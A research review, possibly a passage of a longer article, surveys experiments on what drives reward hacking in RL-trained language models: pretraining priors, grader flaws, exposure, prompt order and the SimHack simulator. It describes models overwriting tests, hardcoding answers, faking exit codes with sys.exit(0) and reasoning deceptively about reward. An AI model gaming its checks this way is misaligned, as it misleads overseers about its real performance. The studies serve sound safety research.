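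The tests came after a few example conversations in which the assistant behaved well, and the researchers told the models that nobody would see their private reasoning. A Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller ones, hacked 4.1% of the time before the documents, 7.2% after the documents in favour of hacking and 2.9% after those against it. The largest model's rates moved in the same directions, but its reasoning changed more than its behaviour. After the documents in favour, the share of its responses that reasoned about maximising reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%.

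Because the two sets differed mainly in what they claimed about Claude, the comparison mostly tests the effect of the model's tendencies. Models that had read either set were also slightly worse at writing correct Python functions than models that had read neither, and they may have hacked somewhat more because they were less able to solve tasks honestly. But this lower ability cannot explain why one set increased hacking and the other reduced it.

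Anthropic then gave the Haiku models more realistic post-training, using either supervised fine-tuning on conversations or RL for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Every version reduced test overwriting to zero or to a rate indistinguishable from zero. Every version also removed the increase in deceptive behaviour, except for one RL variant, where deceptive reasoning was still 1.5% instead of 0.1%. After every kind of post-training, models that had read the documents in favour of hacking still hacked slightly more on the leading requests, though some of these differences may be due to chance. The reduction from the documents against hacking persisted after RL but not after supervised fine-tuning.

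The researchers suggest that RL preserved more because it trains on the model's own samples, while supervised fine-tuning uses samples from another source. This fits the general argument about exploration.

A rate that looks like zero in an evaluation may still matter in training. At 256 rollouts per step, an exploit with a probability of 0.01% first appears after about 39 steps on average. Anthropic's follow-up experiment provides some evidence for this concern. After supervised training for helpfulness, all the models rarely reasoned about reward. The team then trained them with a grader that accepted both proper solutions and technically correct hacks. Hacking increased in every model, but those previously trained on the documents in favour of hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. The documents had therefore had an effect that the evaluation before RL did not detect.

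The documents still differ from ordinary pretraining data. The team wrote them to repeat a few facts and put them all at the end of pretraining, where they would have the most influence. In a normal corpus, such claims would be scattered among trillions of tokens and often contradict one another.

### Supplying the hacks to Olmo

The Anthropic documents described a character, whereas Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used documents that described specific exploits. They chose the Olmo 3 models partly because the developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training, which let the team insert the documents directly after pretraining, before the models had learned to act as assistants. The team trained the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models for two passes over the roughly 70,000 documents, then on 100,000 ordinary instruction examples. The RL stage used programming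 problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them.

With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack in each of their two runs, but only after the researchers changed the training recipe. They sampled more rollouts per prompt, which makes a rare exploit more likely to appear in a group. They also loosened the limit on how much one update can raise a response's probability, which lets the exploit spread faster once it appears. The documents had given the models the necessary knowledge but left their tendency to hack too low for them to learn it under the original settings.

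In a second version of the experiment, the team skipped the documents and described the hacks in the system prompt, which also told the models not to use them. Olmo and GPT-OSS models of both sizes still learned to hack at most settings the team tried. Plain English descriptions led to hacking more consistently than example code did. The team also gave Olmo 7B the same description with six different endings. It learned to hack with all six, soonest when the prompt asked for hacks and latest when it forbade them. The weights and the grader were the same each time, so the differences in timing come from the prompt's effect on the model's tendency to hack.

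When the prompt describes an exploit, the model sees the description at every attempt, while a model that has only read about the exploit in documents must recall it during an ordinary programming task. This may be why the GPT-OSS models learned to hack only when the prompt described the hacks.

It is hard to predict from a model's behaviour before RL whether it will learn to hack. When the prompt described the hacks, GPT-OSS models trained on the documents attempted them more often than the original GPT-OSS models did. The documents generally made no such difference to Olmo, yet only Olmo learned to hack without hints. The study tested documents, prompts and both together, but had no run with neither, so it is unclear how much of Olmo's hacking depended on the documents. The original models never hacked on these problems before RL, so discovery would probably have taken much longer without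 the documents or prompts.

Jose and Stastny held more of the model's knowledge constant by describing the available hacks in every system prompt. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Some runs started from the original model, and others from a version already trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix vulnerabilities. Nearly every run that started from the document-trained version was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. The original model learned to hack more slowly and less reliably.

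Jose and Stastny attribute the difference to both the facts and the positive framing in the documents. The framing probably mattered more, because the original model could already read about the hacks in its prompt. Confirming this would require neutral documents about the same hacks.

### Earlier flaws as a source of later priors

A model can also pick up a tendency to hack from an earlier RL run. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models for this on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The models could see up to three tests, and the rest were hidden. When an answer passed the visible tests, a smaller language model checked it for signs of cheating, such as hardcoded values. Its judgments agreed moderately to substantially with human reviewers' judgments.

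About 4% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing answers were hacks before any training on Countdown-Code, and 41% were hacks after fine-tuning and RL. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% only after RL.

On the puzzles, the models had mostly learned to override the checking function, but on HumanEval they hardcoded the expected answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. One of their examples suggests that the models carried over a more specific habit from the puzzles. When asked for the largest divisor of a number, Qwen2.5-7B returned 1, which was correct for both visible tests, and added a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass. The HumanEval prompts also used the same two-file format as the puzzles, which may have prompted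 this habit.

Reward hacking also transfers between less similar tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model called the Hacker to exploit a flawed reward in one domain, then tested it in others. Learning to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and learning sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. The second increase matters more for discovery, because an exploit that the model uses 28% of the time will appear in almost every group of rollouts from the first step.

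Yudelson and Ivanov studied transfer in much larger models by training Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied collection of flawed coding environments. They gave the models no documents or hints about hacks, so both had to find the exploits during RL. But they arranged the environments in a curriculum to encourage exploration, and both models found their first hacks fairly easily.

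GPT-OSS found an exploit that worked on every task in a set the team had designed to rule out a universal exploit. Every test in the set was a command that reported success through its exit code, and the model learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always exits with code zero. Kimi also found a universal exploit, but neither model came to rely on the one it found. GPT-OSS most often overwrote tests or read the expected outputs, while Kimi most often hardcoded the outputs by hand.

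Both models then attempted hacks and succeeded at them more often in several environments they had not trained on. These included ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and only a hack can pass, and a chess environment where a model can cheat against a strong opponent. In another new environment, which timed a calculation, the trained model mostly worked out the answers before the timer started and reused them. The researchers had instead expected it to speed up the calculation by acquiring more processors than it was allowed.

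Elsewhere the transfer was weak. In a maze task, the model could have searched the file system, found the reward function and gamed it. It rarely searched, but it succeeded when it did. In other tasks it tried the first exploit it came up with and then stopped. Both models also hacked more on software tasks than on others. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a wide range of specific tricks and a mild preference for using them, but not a strong drive to find the flaw in any new environment. They add that longer or better-tuned training might have produced such a drive.

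The training gave the models new knowledge and made them more likely to use it, but did little to make them search more persistently. In a later run with familiar kinds of flaws, a model would therefore find its first hack much sooner, but it might take just as long as before to find a flaw that requires several steps of investigation. Kimi began with a lower tendency to hack than GPT-OSS, and it never found a hack in one of the environments based on real software repairs. Its prior is one possible reason, but the researchers also had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi.

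These results support Gui's explanation that coding models searched for leaked answers where none existed because earlier environments had rewarded the search. A developer who inspects only the current grader cannot tell where such a habit came from.

Training a model to have good values does not necessarily cancel this effect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two versions of GPT-OSS 20B on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. Both had already gone through character training, which aims to give a model a stable set of values, and both still learned to hack. Character training may have changed how the models described themselves without making the exploits so rare that the models never found them.

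### How far back the evidence reaches

None of these experiments varied pretraining itself. Khalifa and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data, Yudelson and Ivanov added an RL stage, and the document experiments continued training models that had already trained on most of their text. The experiments show that a prior can affect hacking, but they don't measure how much of an ordinary model's prior comes from pretraining.

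Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did vary it. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One model read ordinary web text, and another read the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then described high-stakes situations to each model and had it choose between a good and a bad action. The models chose the bad action at these rates:

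| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Pretraining text clearly affected these choices, and part of the effect survived post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the post-trained model that had been pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the text about well-behaved AI only in the last 10% of pretraining still gave most of the benefit. The document experiments also added text at the end, which makes them somewhat more informative about pretraining than they might appear.

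Choosing between two written options is very different from overwriting a test, however. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model about the size of o4-mini on the same synthetic documents, then trained it to reason with fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and question answering. The resulting models still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions like those above. But models trained on documents about good AI, bad AI or neither showed no clear difference on average in tasks where they had to act, including coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating.

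This counts against the idea that general stories about AI strongly affect reward hacking after a lot of RL. It is weaker evidence about text on specific exploits, because the documents were mostly about topics like deception and power-seeking, from which a model could not have learned how to beat a test suite. OpenAI also measured hacking on a separate evaluation after training, so its results don't show whether the documents would have changed how soon a model discovers an exploit in a flawed environment.

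Research on mathematical reasoning gives a more direct reason to expect pretraining to affect reward hacking. When models are pretrained from scratch on known mixtures of data, RL tends to make one pattern from that data dominant, and which one depends on the model's size. RL could make an exploit dominant in the same way if pretraining had made the model likely enough to sample it.

Geodesic, whose members took part in the pretraining experiment, writes in *announcing geodesic research* that the field has not seriously tested how much can be achieved before the RL stage that builds capabilities. For reward hacking, a proper test would pretrain otherwise identical models on different amounts of text about exploits, put them in the same flawed environment, and record when each starts to hack. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could run the RL half of such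 a test now. But those models differ in what they read about the character of AI systems, whereas a model probably needs to have read about exit codes and test files to find the `sys.exit(0)` exploit.

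## Experiments that keep the model and change the training environment

A developer who has already chosen a model can still change almost everything else about a training run. The simplest change is to add or remove a loophole, as in the comparison of Qwen3-4B with and without the `run_tests()` loophole. Other studies vary which exploit the grader rewards, the difficulty of the task, the order of the prompts or the number of rollouts.

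### Rewarding a secret word

Prime Intellect planted an exploit that has nothing to do with the task. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model, writes a short text and earns the reward

(1 − w) × v + w × h

Here v is the visible score for following the prompt's instructions, and h is 1 if the text contains a secret word and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w sets how much the word counts. The prompt never mentions the secret reward, so the model can discover it only by happening to write the word. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

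Some words are more common than others, so changing the secret word changes the exploit's baseline rate without changing the model or the prompt. The researchers asked for a story about an ancient forest, with no other constraints, and rewarded a different word in each run:

| Secret word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
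| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

More common words took over sooner. Above a baseline rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate made a word take over three to five steps sooner. The table doesn't really support Prime Intellect's description of the relationship as flatter below 1%, where the search for a first example supposedly takes most of the time. "Copper" and "ocean" took about equally long, but "Tuesday", at half the rate of "copper", took more than twice as long.

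The low rates are also very uncertain. All six are multiples of 1/640, so the researchers probably sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. If each batch contained 128 stories, a word with a true rate of 1 in 640 would take about five steps on average to appear. Most of the delay for "Tuesday" would then come from slow growth after the first example.

The words also differ in how well they suit the story. "Copper" fits easily, for example as a copper key. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the rest of the story too. "Iron" became more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. "Tuesday" may have spread slowly partly because the model had to learn to write a different kind of story.

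### Is any exploit too rare to matter?

Prime Intellect concludes that hacks have no "rarity floor", meaning that a low baseline rate delays an exploit but doesn't make it safe. The "Tuesday" run is a good reason not to ignore a behaviour that appears once in several hundred samples. But even the rarest word in the study appeared before training, so the result doesn't extend to exploits that a run would probably never sample.

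*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a grader that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word or phrase. When the chosen word was "python", Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote it during training. The exploit was therefore never rewarded, and the model learned arithmetic about as well as with a correct grader.

An exploit can also fail to spread when it is fairly common. In another run by Egashira and colleagues, the phrase "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of the starting model's responses, almost 40 times as often as "Tuesday". The model did not learn to exploit it, and by the end of training it answered about 89% of the problems correctly. Before training, responses with the phrase were correct less often than average, and the researchers found that rewarding correct answers tends to make such phrases rarer.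 The forest stories had no stated constraints to satisfy, so "Tuesday" probably had much less competition.

More training can teach a model a rarer behaviour. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small models from scratch on puzzle games in which a familiar tool occasionally stops working. They studied a useful behaviour, switching to another tool after repeated failures, and controlled how often it appeared in the pretraining games. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 relevant decisions, no RL run of normal length learned it. RL even reduced the small probability that the models gave to rare switches by between a quarter and a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch.

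That result supports the claim that models can learn rare behaviours, but slowly. It also means that an exploit that becomes rarer during a short run can still take over in a longer one.

Making a flaw harder to find has a similar effect. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems with a hint that served as a loophole. The hint was either direct or took one, two or three steps to work out. More complex hints slowed training, but the reward eventually came close to its maximum with every type of hint.

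### Tasks that are too easy or impossible

In its next experiments, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" and gave the model detailed instructions. One prompt asked for a text about the benefits of exercise that would pass nine checks, such as having exactly five sentences, no commas and no capital letters. The prompts were the same in every run, but the researchers changed which checks counted and how the checks combined into the visible score:

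| Rule for the visible score | Visible score during training | Steps until half of the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking was slowest when the model could gradually improve its visible score. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between two learning signals. If every text fails the visible task, or every text passes, the visible score can't separate better texts from worse ones, and the secret word is the only thing left to learn.

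Suppose one text in a group of 16 contains "silver", and the word makes up 20% of the reward. Under the advantage formula, if all 16 texts have the same visible score, the text with "silver" gets the maximum advantage of 3.87. If the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the text with "silver" has an average visible score, its advantage is only about 1.1. Most of the differences in reward then come from how well the texts follow the instructions, so training mainly teaches the model to follow them.

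Adding a rule to block an exploit can make the exploit more common. Prime Intellect added a rule against any word containing the letter "v", which rules out "silver". Hacking increased because so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible score could no longer rise very far.

A system prompt warning the model not to write about metals or metallic colours also backfired. "Silver" took over after 41 steps, compared with 64 without the warning. In a three-billion-parameter version of Llama, it took 53 steps instead of 66. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely, and that small models don't handle the word "not" very well. These differences may be partly chance, because the table gives 58 steps rather than 64 for what seems to be the same setup without the warning.

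The finding that very easy tasks encourage hacking depends on how the grader combines its rewards. The secret word earns a bonus on top of a perfect visible score, so a model that has mastered the task can still gain by adding the word. A pass-or-fail grader would give that model no extra reward for it.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested how problem difficulty affects reward hacking under a pass-or-fail grader. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging the answers. The model initially solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. It learned to exploit the judge only on the hard problems in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, and only on the easy problems in none. The judges accepted the exploits equally often on both sets, but an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large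 on hard problems, because fewer of the other answers passed. The two sets also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

Hard tasks can also make a model try exploits more often, even without further training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, with planted ways to cheat and five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. A harder training set could therefore increase both how many hacks a model samples and how strongly each one is reinforced.

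### One loophole, many training recipes

Deng and colleagues collected a much larger set of runs to find out whether developers can predict the onset of hacking before training starts. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on Leetcode problems, recording 325 RL runs and more than 19 million rollouts.

In 305 of the runs, the model could overwrite `run_tests()`. In the other 20, the prompt asked for the most minimalist code that would pass the examples shown, and the model could earn the full reward by hardcoding those examples. A rollout in these 20 runs counted as a hack only if it passed all the visible examples and none of the other tests, which excluded partly correct programs.

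A higher baseline rate did not always lead to an earlier onset. One starting model hacked more often than another before training but took much longer to reach onset. These models also differed in other ways, but the onset still moved considerably when the researchers kept the same starting model and changed only the prompt order, the number of rollouts or the learning rate.

Repeated runs of the same recipe also gave different results. The team ran each of eight recipes ten times, then used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, with an average error of 23.5%. A developer who tries each recipe only once could easily choose the wrong one.

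### How SimHack predicts onset

The team's simulator, SimHack, doesn't model the network's weights. It tracks only how likely the model is to produce a correct answer, a hack or something else on each prompt. A prediction works as follows:

1. Sample many rollouts from the starting model on every prompt and record the share of each kind.
2. Take the prompts that the recipe uses at the next step and randomly draw simulated rollouts from those probabilities.
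3. Give each simulated rollout a reward and compare it with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. Use the results to adjust the probabilities on every prompt, including those not used at this step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run and note the onset.
6. Simulate the whole run 100 times to see how much the onset varies.

The fourth step contains most of the modelling. For each prompt, the simulator stores a number Δ for how far training has moved the logit of a hack from its starting value, and another for the logit of a correct answer. Leaving out a term that smooths changes over time, the update is

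new Δ = (1 + η × a) × Δ + η × b

Here η is the learning rate, and a and b depend on the rollouts drawn at that step. The term with b adds a new change, while the term with a strengthens or weakens the changes made so far. The simulator learns how strongly the rollouts on each prompt affect every other prompt. A rewarded hack on one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on a problem the run has not reached yet.

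Deng and colleagues fitted these influences to ten real runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe, and then predicted the onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model take.

On average, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3%. The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean the simulator ordered all eight recipes correctly. Using the median of five real runs as the prediction gave a correlation of only 0.67. The simulator can do better because a median of five real runs is noisier than a median of 100 simulated runs.

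The recipe with the lowest learning rate of the eight makes the average error look slightly better than it should, because its error was exactly zero for both the simulator and the real runs. This is probably because hardly any of these runs hacked, and the study records the last step as the onset for runs that never reach it. Without this recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

The simulator was also less useful for predicting unusually early onsets. Its error score for the step by which 20% of runs have reached onset was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for five real runs. A developer who wants to stop training before the earliest runs start hacking would gain little from the simulator.

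### Prompt order

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to look for prompt orders that delay hacking. They designed several orders by hand, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and tested them in real training. They compared these with a random order and three simple rules: easy problems first, hack-prone problems first, and hack-prone problems last. The four orders delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average, almost doubling the training time before onset. Before onset, the model's rate of correct answers without hacks was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

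The study did not test the hand-designed orders that the simulator ruled out, so some of the delay may come from how the researchers designed the orders rather than from using the simulator to choose among them.

Training on easy problems first is common, but it led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. The researchers suggest this happens because the hard problems come last, when few correct answers remain to compete with the hacks. This agrees with the finding that exploits receive the most reinforcement on problems the model can't solve.

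The fitted influences can also be used to rank prompts by how likely they are to spread hacking to other prompts. In the environment with visible examples, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were common and obvious hardcoding was much rarer, but hardcoding still came to dominate. One of the highest-ranked prompts was to count the ways to colour a grid, and the model's program returned the right number for each grid size in the examples and 0 for any other size. Removing the highest-ranked prompts might delay hacking more than removing the prompts with the most hacks.

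### More rollouts, or larger groups?

Deng and colleagues also found that raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 can make hacking start earlier. Each step still used 16 prompts, so the total number of rollouts per step rose from 256 to 512 or 1,024. This gave the model more chances to find the exploit at each step, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of comparing more rollouts with each other.

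Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the group size in their puzzle games while fixing the total number of attempts at 102,400. Larger groups made the model less likely to learn the rare behaviour. In one comparison, the model learned it in 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 or 16, but in only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

The best predictor of whether a run learned the behaviour was the expected number of groups with at least one success, which follows from the same formula as the waiting time for a first exploit. A run had a 10% chance of learning the behaviour with 10 such groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and a 90% chance with 80.

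The familiar tool fails permanently in only 5% of the puzzles, so switching can help only there. Suppose an attempt at one of those puzzles has a 2% chance of switching and winning. With groups of 4, the run has 25,600 groups. Of these, 1,280 are on such puzzles, and about 99 of those contain a success. With groups of 256, the run has 400 groups and only 20 are on such puzzles. Nearly all 20 contain a success, but that is still well below 35. The larger groups contain many more successes each, but a second success in a group adds little.

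If exploits behave the same way, doubling the rollouts per prompt will probably speed up hacking when the number of prompts stays the same, and may slow it down when the number of prompts is halved. The threshold of 35 won't apply to other settings, though. Even within the puzzle experiments, it rose two- to threefold with a lower learning rate.

### When the baseline rate is a good predictor

The baseline rate predicts fairly well the order in which exploits take over in Prime Intellect's experiment, but it doesn't reliably predict onset in Deng and colleagues' experiments. Part of the reason is that Prime Intellect compared words under a single recipe, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different models and recipes. Prime Intellect's secret word also always earned its bonus, while some of the hacks Deng and colleagues counted earned no extra reward, because they counted an overwritten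 test as a hack even if the attempt failed.

Lyu and colleagues include the grader's response in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = rollouts per step × baseline rate × share of attempts that the grader accepts

Exposure is the number of rewarded exploits that a developer should expect per step at the start of training. In the experiment, the exploits were worthless answers that language-model judges sometimes accept, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers first fine-tuned the model to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer at different rates. The model then learned to exploit a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first exploit whose use rose sharply was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting that exploit from the baseline rate alone would have been right in only 2 of those runs, and predicting it from the judge's acceptance rate alone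 would have been right in 6.

When a secret word always earns its bonus, its exposure depends only on the baseline rate, which explains why that rate worked well for Prime Intellect. Lyu and colleagues also found that the time until an exploit took off was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. This relationship would fit the long delay for "Tuesday" better than one that flattens at low rates.

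Changing only the judge, while keeping the same starting models, shows the grader's effect most directly. One judge accepted the answer "{" on 63% of problems, and the model learned to exploit it in all three runs on hard problems. Another accepted "{" on only 13%, and the model exploited it in one run of three. The first judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, so a developer choosing by that accuracy would have picked the one that the model exploited more often.

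Egashira and colleagues varied how often a single exploit earned reward. When every answer containing "python" was rewarded, the models wrote Python-like code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell to almost zero. When such answers earned the undeserved reward only half the time, the models no longer exploited the word.

Exposure predicts which exploit takes off first, but does not fully predict what happens afterwards. In some runs, the model later switched to an exploit that the judge accepted more often. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the leading exploit blocked, the model found another after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

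### Exploits that work on many prompts

Two graders with the same error rate can have very different effects. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the grader's error rate.

Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the rewarded responses. Training reduced that share to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share after training averaged 16%, with large differences between runs. At three times the learning rate, the share of this single wrong answer rose by 60 percentage points. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems with the same accepted wrong answer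 no longer made a difference.

The results with the copies suggest that shared weights are the cause. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on other problems too, and rejecting it on any problem makes it less likely. Training on all the other problems therefore discourages an exploit that works on only one. This may help explain why Qwen3 started slowly in EleutherAI's testbed, where most exploits worked on few problems.

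How many problems a flaw affects matters for deciding which flaws to fix first. Li and colleagues compared removing one wrong answer that the grader accepted on every problem with removing wrong answers that were each accepted on only one. Both repairs removed the same number of grading errors, but removing the shared answer led to higher true accuracy, by 8 percentage points at one learning rate and 38 at a higher one.

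Gaps in real test suites are often specific to one task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on short Python problems, using either the original tests or a much larger set. Wrong programs earned more reward on tasks whose original tests had looked leaky in a check before training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The larger set stopped these programs from inflating the scores but barely improved the model's ability. According to Li and colleagues, the trained model's wrong programs seem to be ones the original model already wrote, so training may not have taught it any new way to cheat.

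### Small models and known loopholes

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than eight billion parameters, because small models are practical to train hundreds of times. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model and saw the same patterns. But the exploits in their experiment were words and approximate answers, which a model can produce without understanding the grader. The baseline rate may be much less useful for predicting the onset of reward hacking in a model that deliberately looks for flaws.

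The researchers also chose exploits they could detect automatically, and often had to make them more common first. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of about 175,000 responses from Lyu and colleagues' model matched any of the 14 patterns, and three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. SimHack requires reference runs in which a detector has already labelled hacking. Neither planting patterns nor using SimHack can measure an exploit that nobody has thought of, such as the universal one that GPT-OSS 120B found in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments.

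## Can hacking be blamed on the flaw or on the model alone?

Asking what caused a trained model to hack can mean three things: (1) whether the hacking would have happened without the flaw, or without the model's prior tendencies; (2) why one run hacked and another did not; or (3) what share of the hacking is due to each cause, such as 70% to the flaw and 30% to the prior. Experiments can answer the first two questions, but the third usually has no useful answer.

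### Was the flaw necessary, or the prior?

In on-policy training, hacking requires both a grader flaw and a policy that can produce the exploit. The six models that learned honest arithmetic in Countdown-Code did not hack, even though their grader was flawed. The coding models that Gui tested had a tendency to look for exploits. They searched for leaked answers, but the sandbox contained none.

Reward hacking requires a flawed grader by definition, because a perfect grader never rewards a hack. But a model's tendency to hack could still grow under a perfect grader. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* cites evidence that training on correct outcomes can increase hacking if the reasoning behind them contains exploit-oriented thinking.

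Reward hacking requires some flaw in the grader, but it may not require a particular one. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a model's main exploit, the model soon found another.

### The case for blaming the flaw

Cheating earns reward because the grader has a flaw. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B learned to hack only when the `run_tests()` loophole was present. The model's prior also changes throughout a run, while the flaw stays the same until somebody fixes it. In Geodesic's toy model, the exact update always ends at the behaviour with the highest reward, so with enough training the prior affects only how long that takes.

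A much larger model provides similar evidence. *training a misaligned reward seeker* describes an Opus-class Anthropic model that learned to hack during RL in many production environments that were vulnerable to hacks. The researchers consider this a plausible proxy for a real training run without their usual work on preventing and detecting hacks. If they are right, their ordinary models behave better largely because of that work. But the work includes catching hacks as well as fixing graders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the grader flaws.

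### The case for blaming the prior

Almost every grader has flaws, so flaws alone can't explain why some models hack and others don't. For example, any finite test suite will accept hardcoded answers. Yet EleutherAI found that GPT-OSS models generalised hacking across coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Anthropic raised or lowered hacking by training models on documents about reward hacking, and the change often lasted through later training.

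*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluations, cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the grader 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a variant trained with RL, 13.9% of the time. The survey calls this difference only suggestive, because hacking rates also depend on the tasks and on the software around the model. It recommends that researchers report whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs they did, how they decided what counted as a hack, and whether the behaviour continued once they closed the loophole. Without that last check, a study can show that two models differ but not what either would do under a sound grader.

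The practical argument for blaming the model's prior tendencies may be stronger than the statistical one. If developers can't remove every grader flaw, they need models that don't search for them.

### The case for blaming the training dynamics

Prime Intellect argues that the same reward function may or may not produce hacking, depending on how training unfolds. It says hacking requires that the exploit's reward differ between rollouts in a batch, that the model have some chance of producing the exploit, and that the learning signal from the intended task not overwhelm the signal from the exploit. In its keyword study, changing only how the visible score worked delayed the exploit's takeover from 38 steps to 77. Deng and colleagues changed when hacking began by changing only the order of the prompts.

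The keyword runs also show that the exploit's signal was strongest around the time half the texts contained the secret word. The hidden reward varied most between texts within two steps of that point, then stopped varying because nearly every text contained the word.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives this view more precise support. Let a be the share of answers that the grader accepts, and h the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then a × (1 − h). When training raises a, correctness still falls if

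a × (growth of h) > (1 − h) × (growth of a)

For example, if a rises from 50% to 60% while h rises from 10% to 30%, the reward improves but correct answers fall from 45% to 42%. In the paper's simulations, correctness kept rising in one run but fell after a brief rise in another, even though both started with the same values of a and h. The runs differed only in the features of the answers that the grader rejected, which affected how learning from those answers carried over to correct answers and hacks. A developer therefore can't always predict the outcome by measuring the flaw and the baseline rate.

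Still, gradient dynamics can't produce hacking by themselves. Prime Intellect's conditions include a flaw that rewards the exploit and a prior that gives the model some chance of producing it. Its argument adds the training recipe as a third factor and explains how the three combine. Prime Intellect calls its view complementary to the usual one, which is fairer than its later claim to reframe hacking "from a specification problem to a gradient dynamics problem".

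### The explanation depends on the comparison

These cases rest on experiments that hold different things fixed:

| Held fixed | Changed | Result | What explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code and its flaw | Starting model | Two of eight models learned to hack | The prior |
| Qwen3-4B | Loophole present or absent | 79% or about 0% hacking | The flaw |
| Model and loophole | Prompt order | Hacking started earlier or later | The recipe |

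A grader's flaw and a model's prior tendencies can both explain the same hack. The flaw explains it when the run is compared with an otherwise identical run under a sound grader, and the prior tendencies explain it when the comparison is with a different model that stayed honest under the same grader. People who disagree about the cause of a hack may be making different comparisons.

Some comparisons between hackable tasks and other tasks don't isolate the effect of the flaw. Rajan looked at 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found that models passed tasks that an AI attacker could hack 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. This gap suggests that weak tests inflated the models' scores, but the hackable tasks are also easier to pass honestly, because an attacker can hack a task only if it can write some patch that passes.

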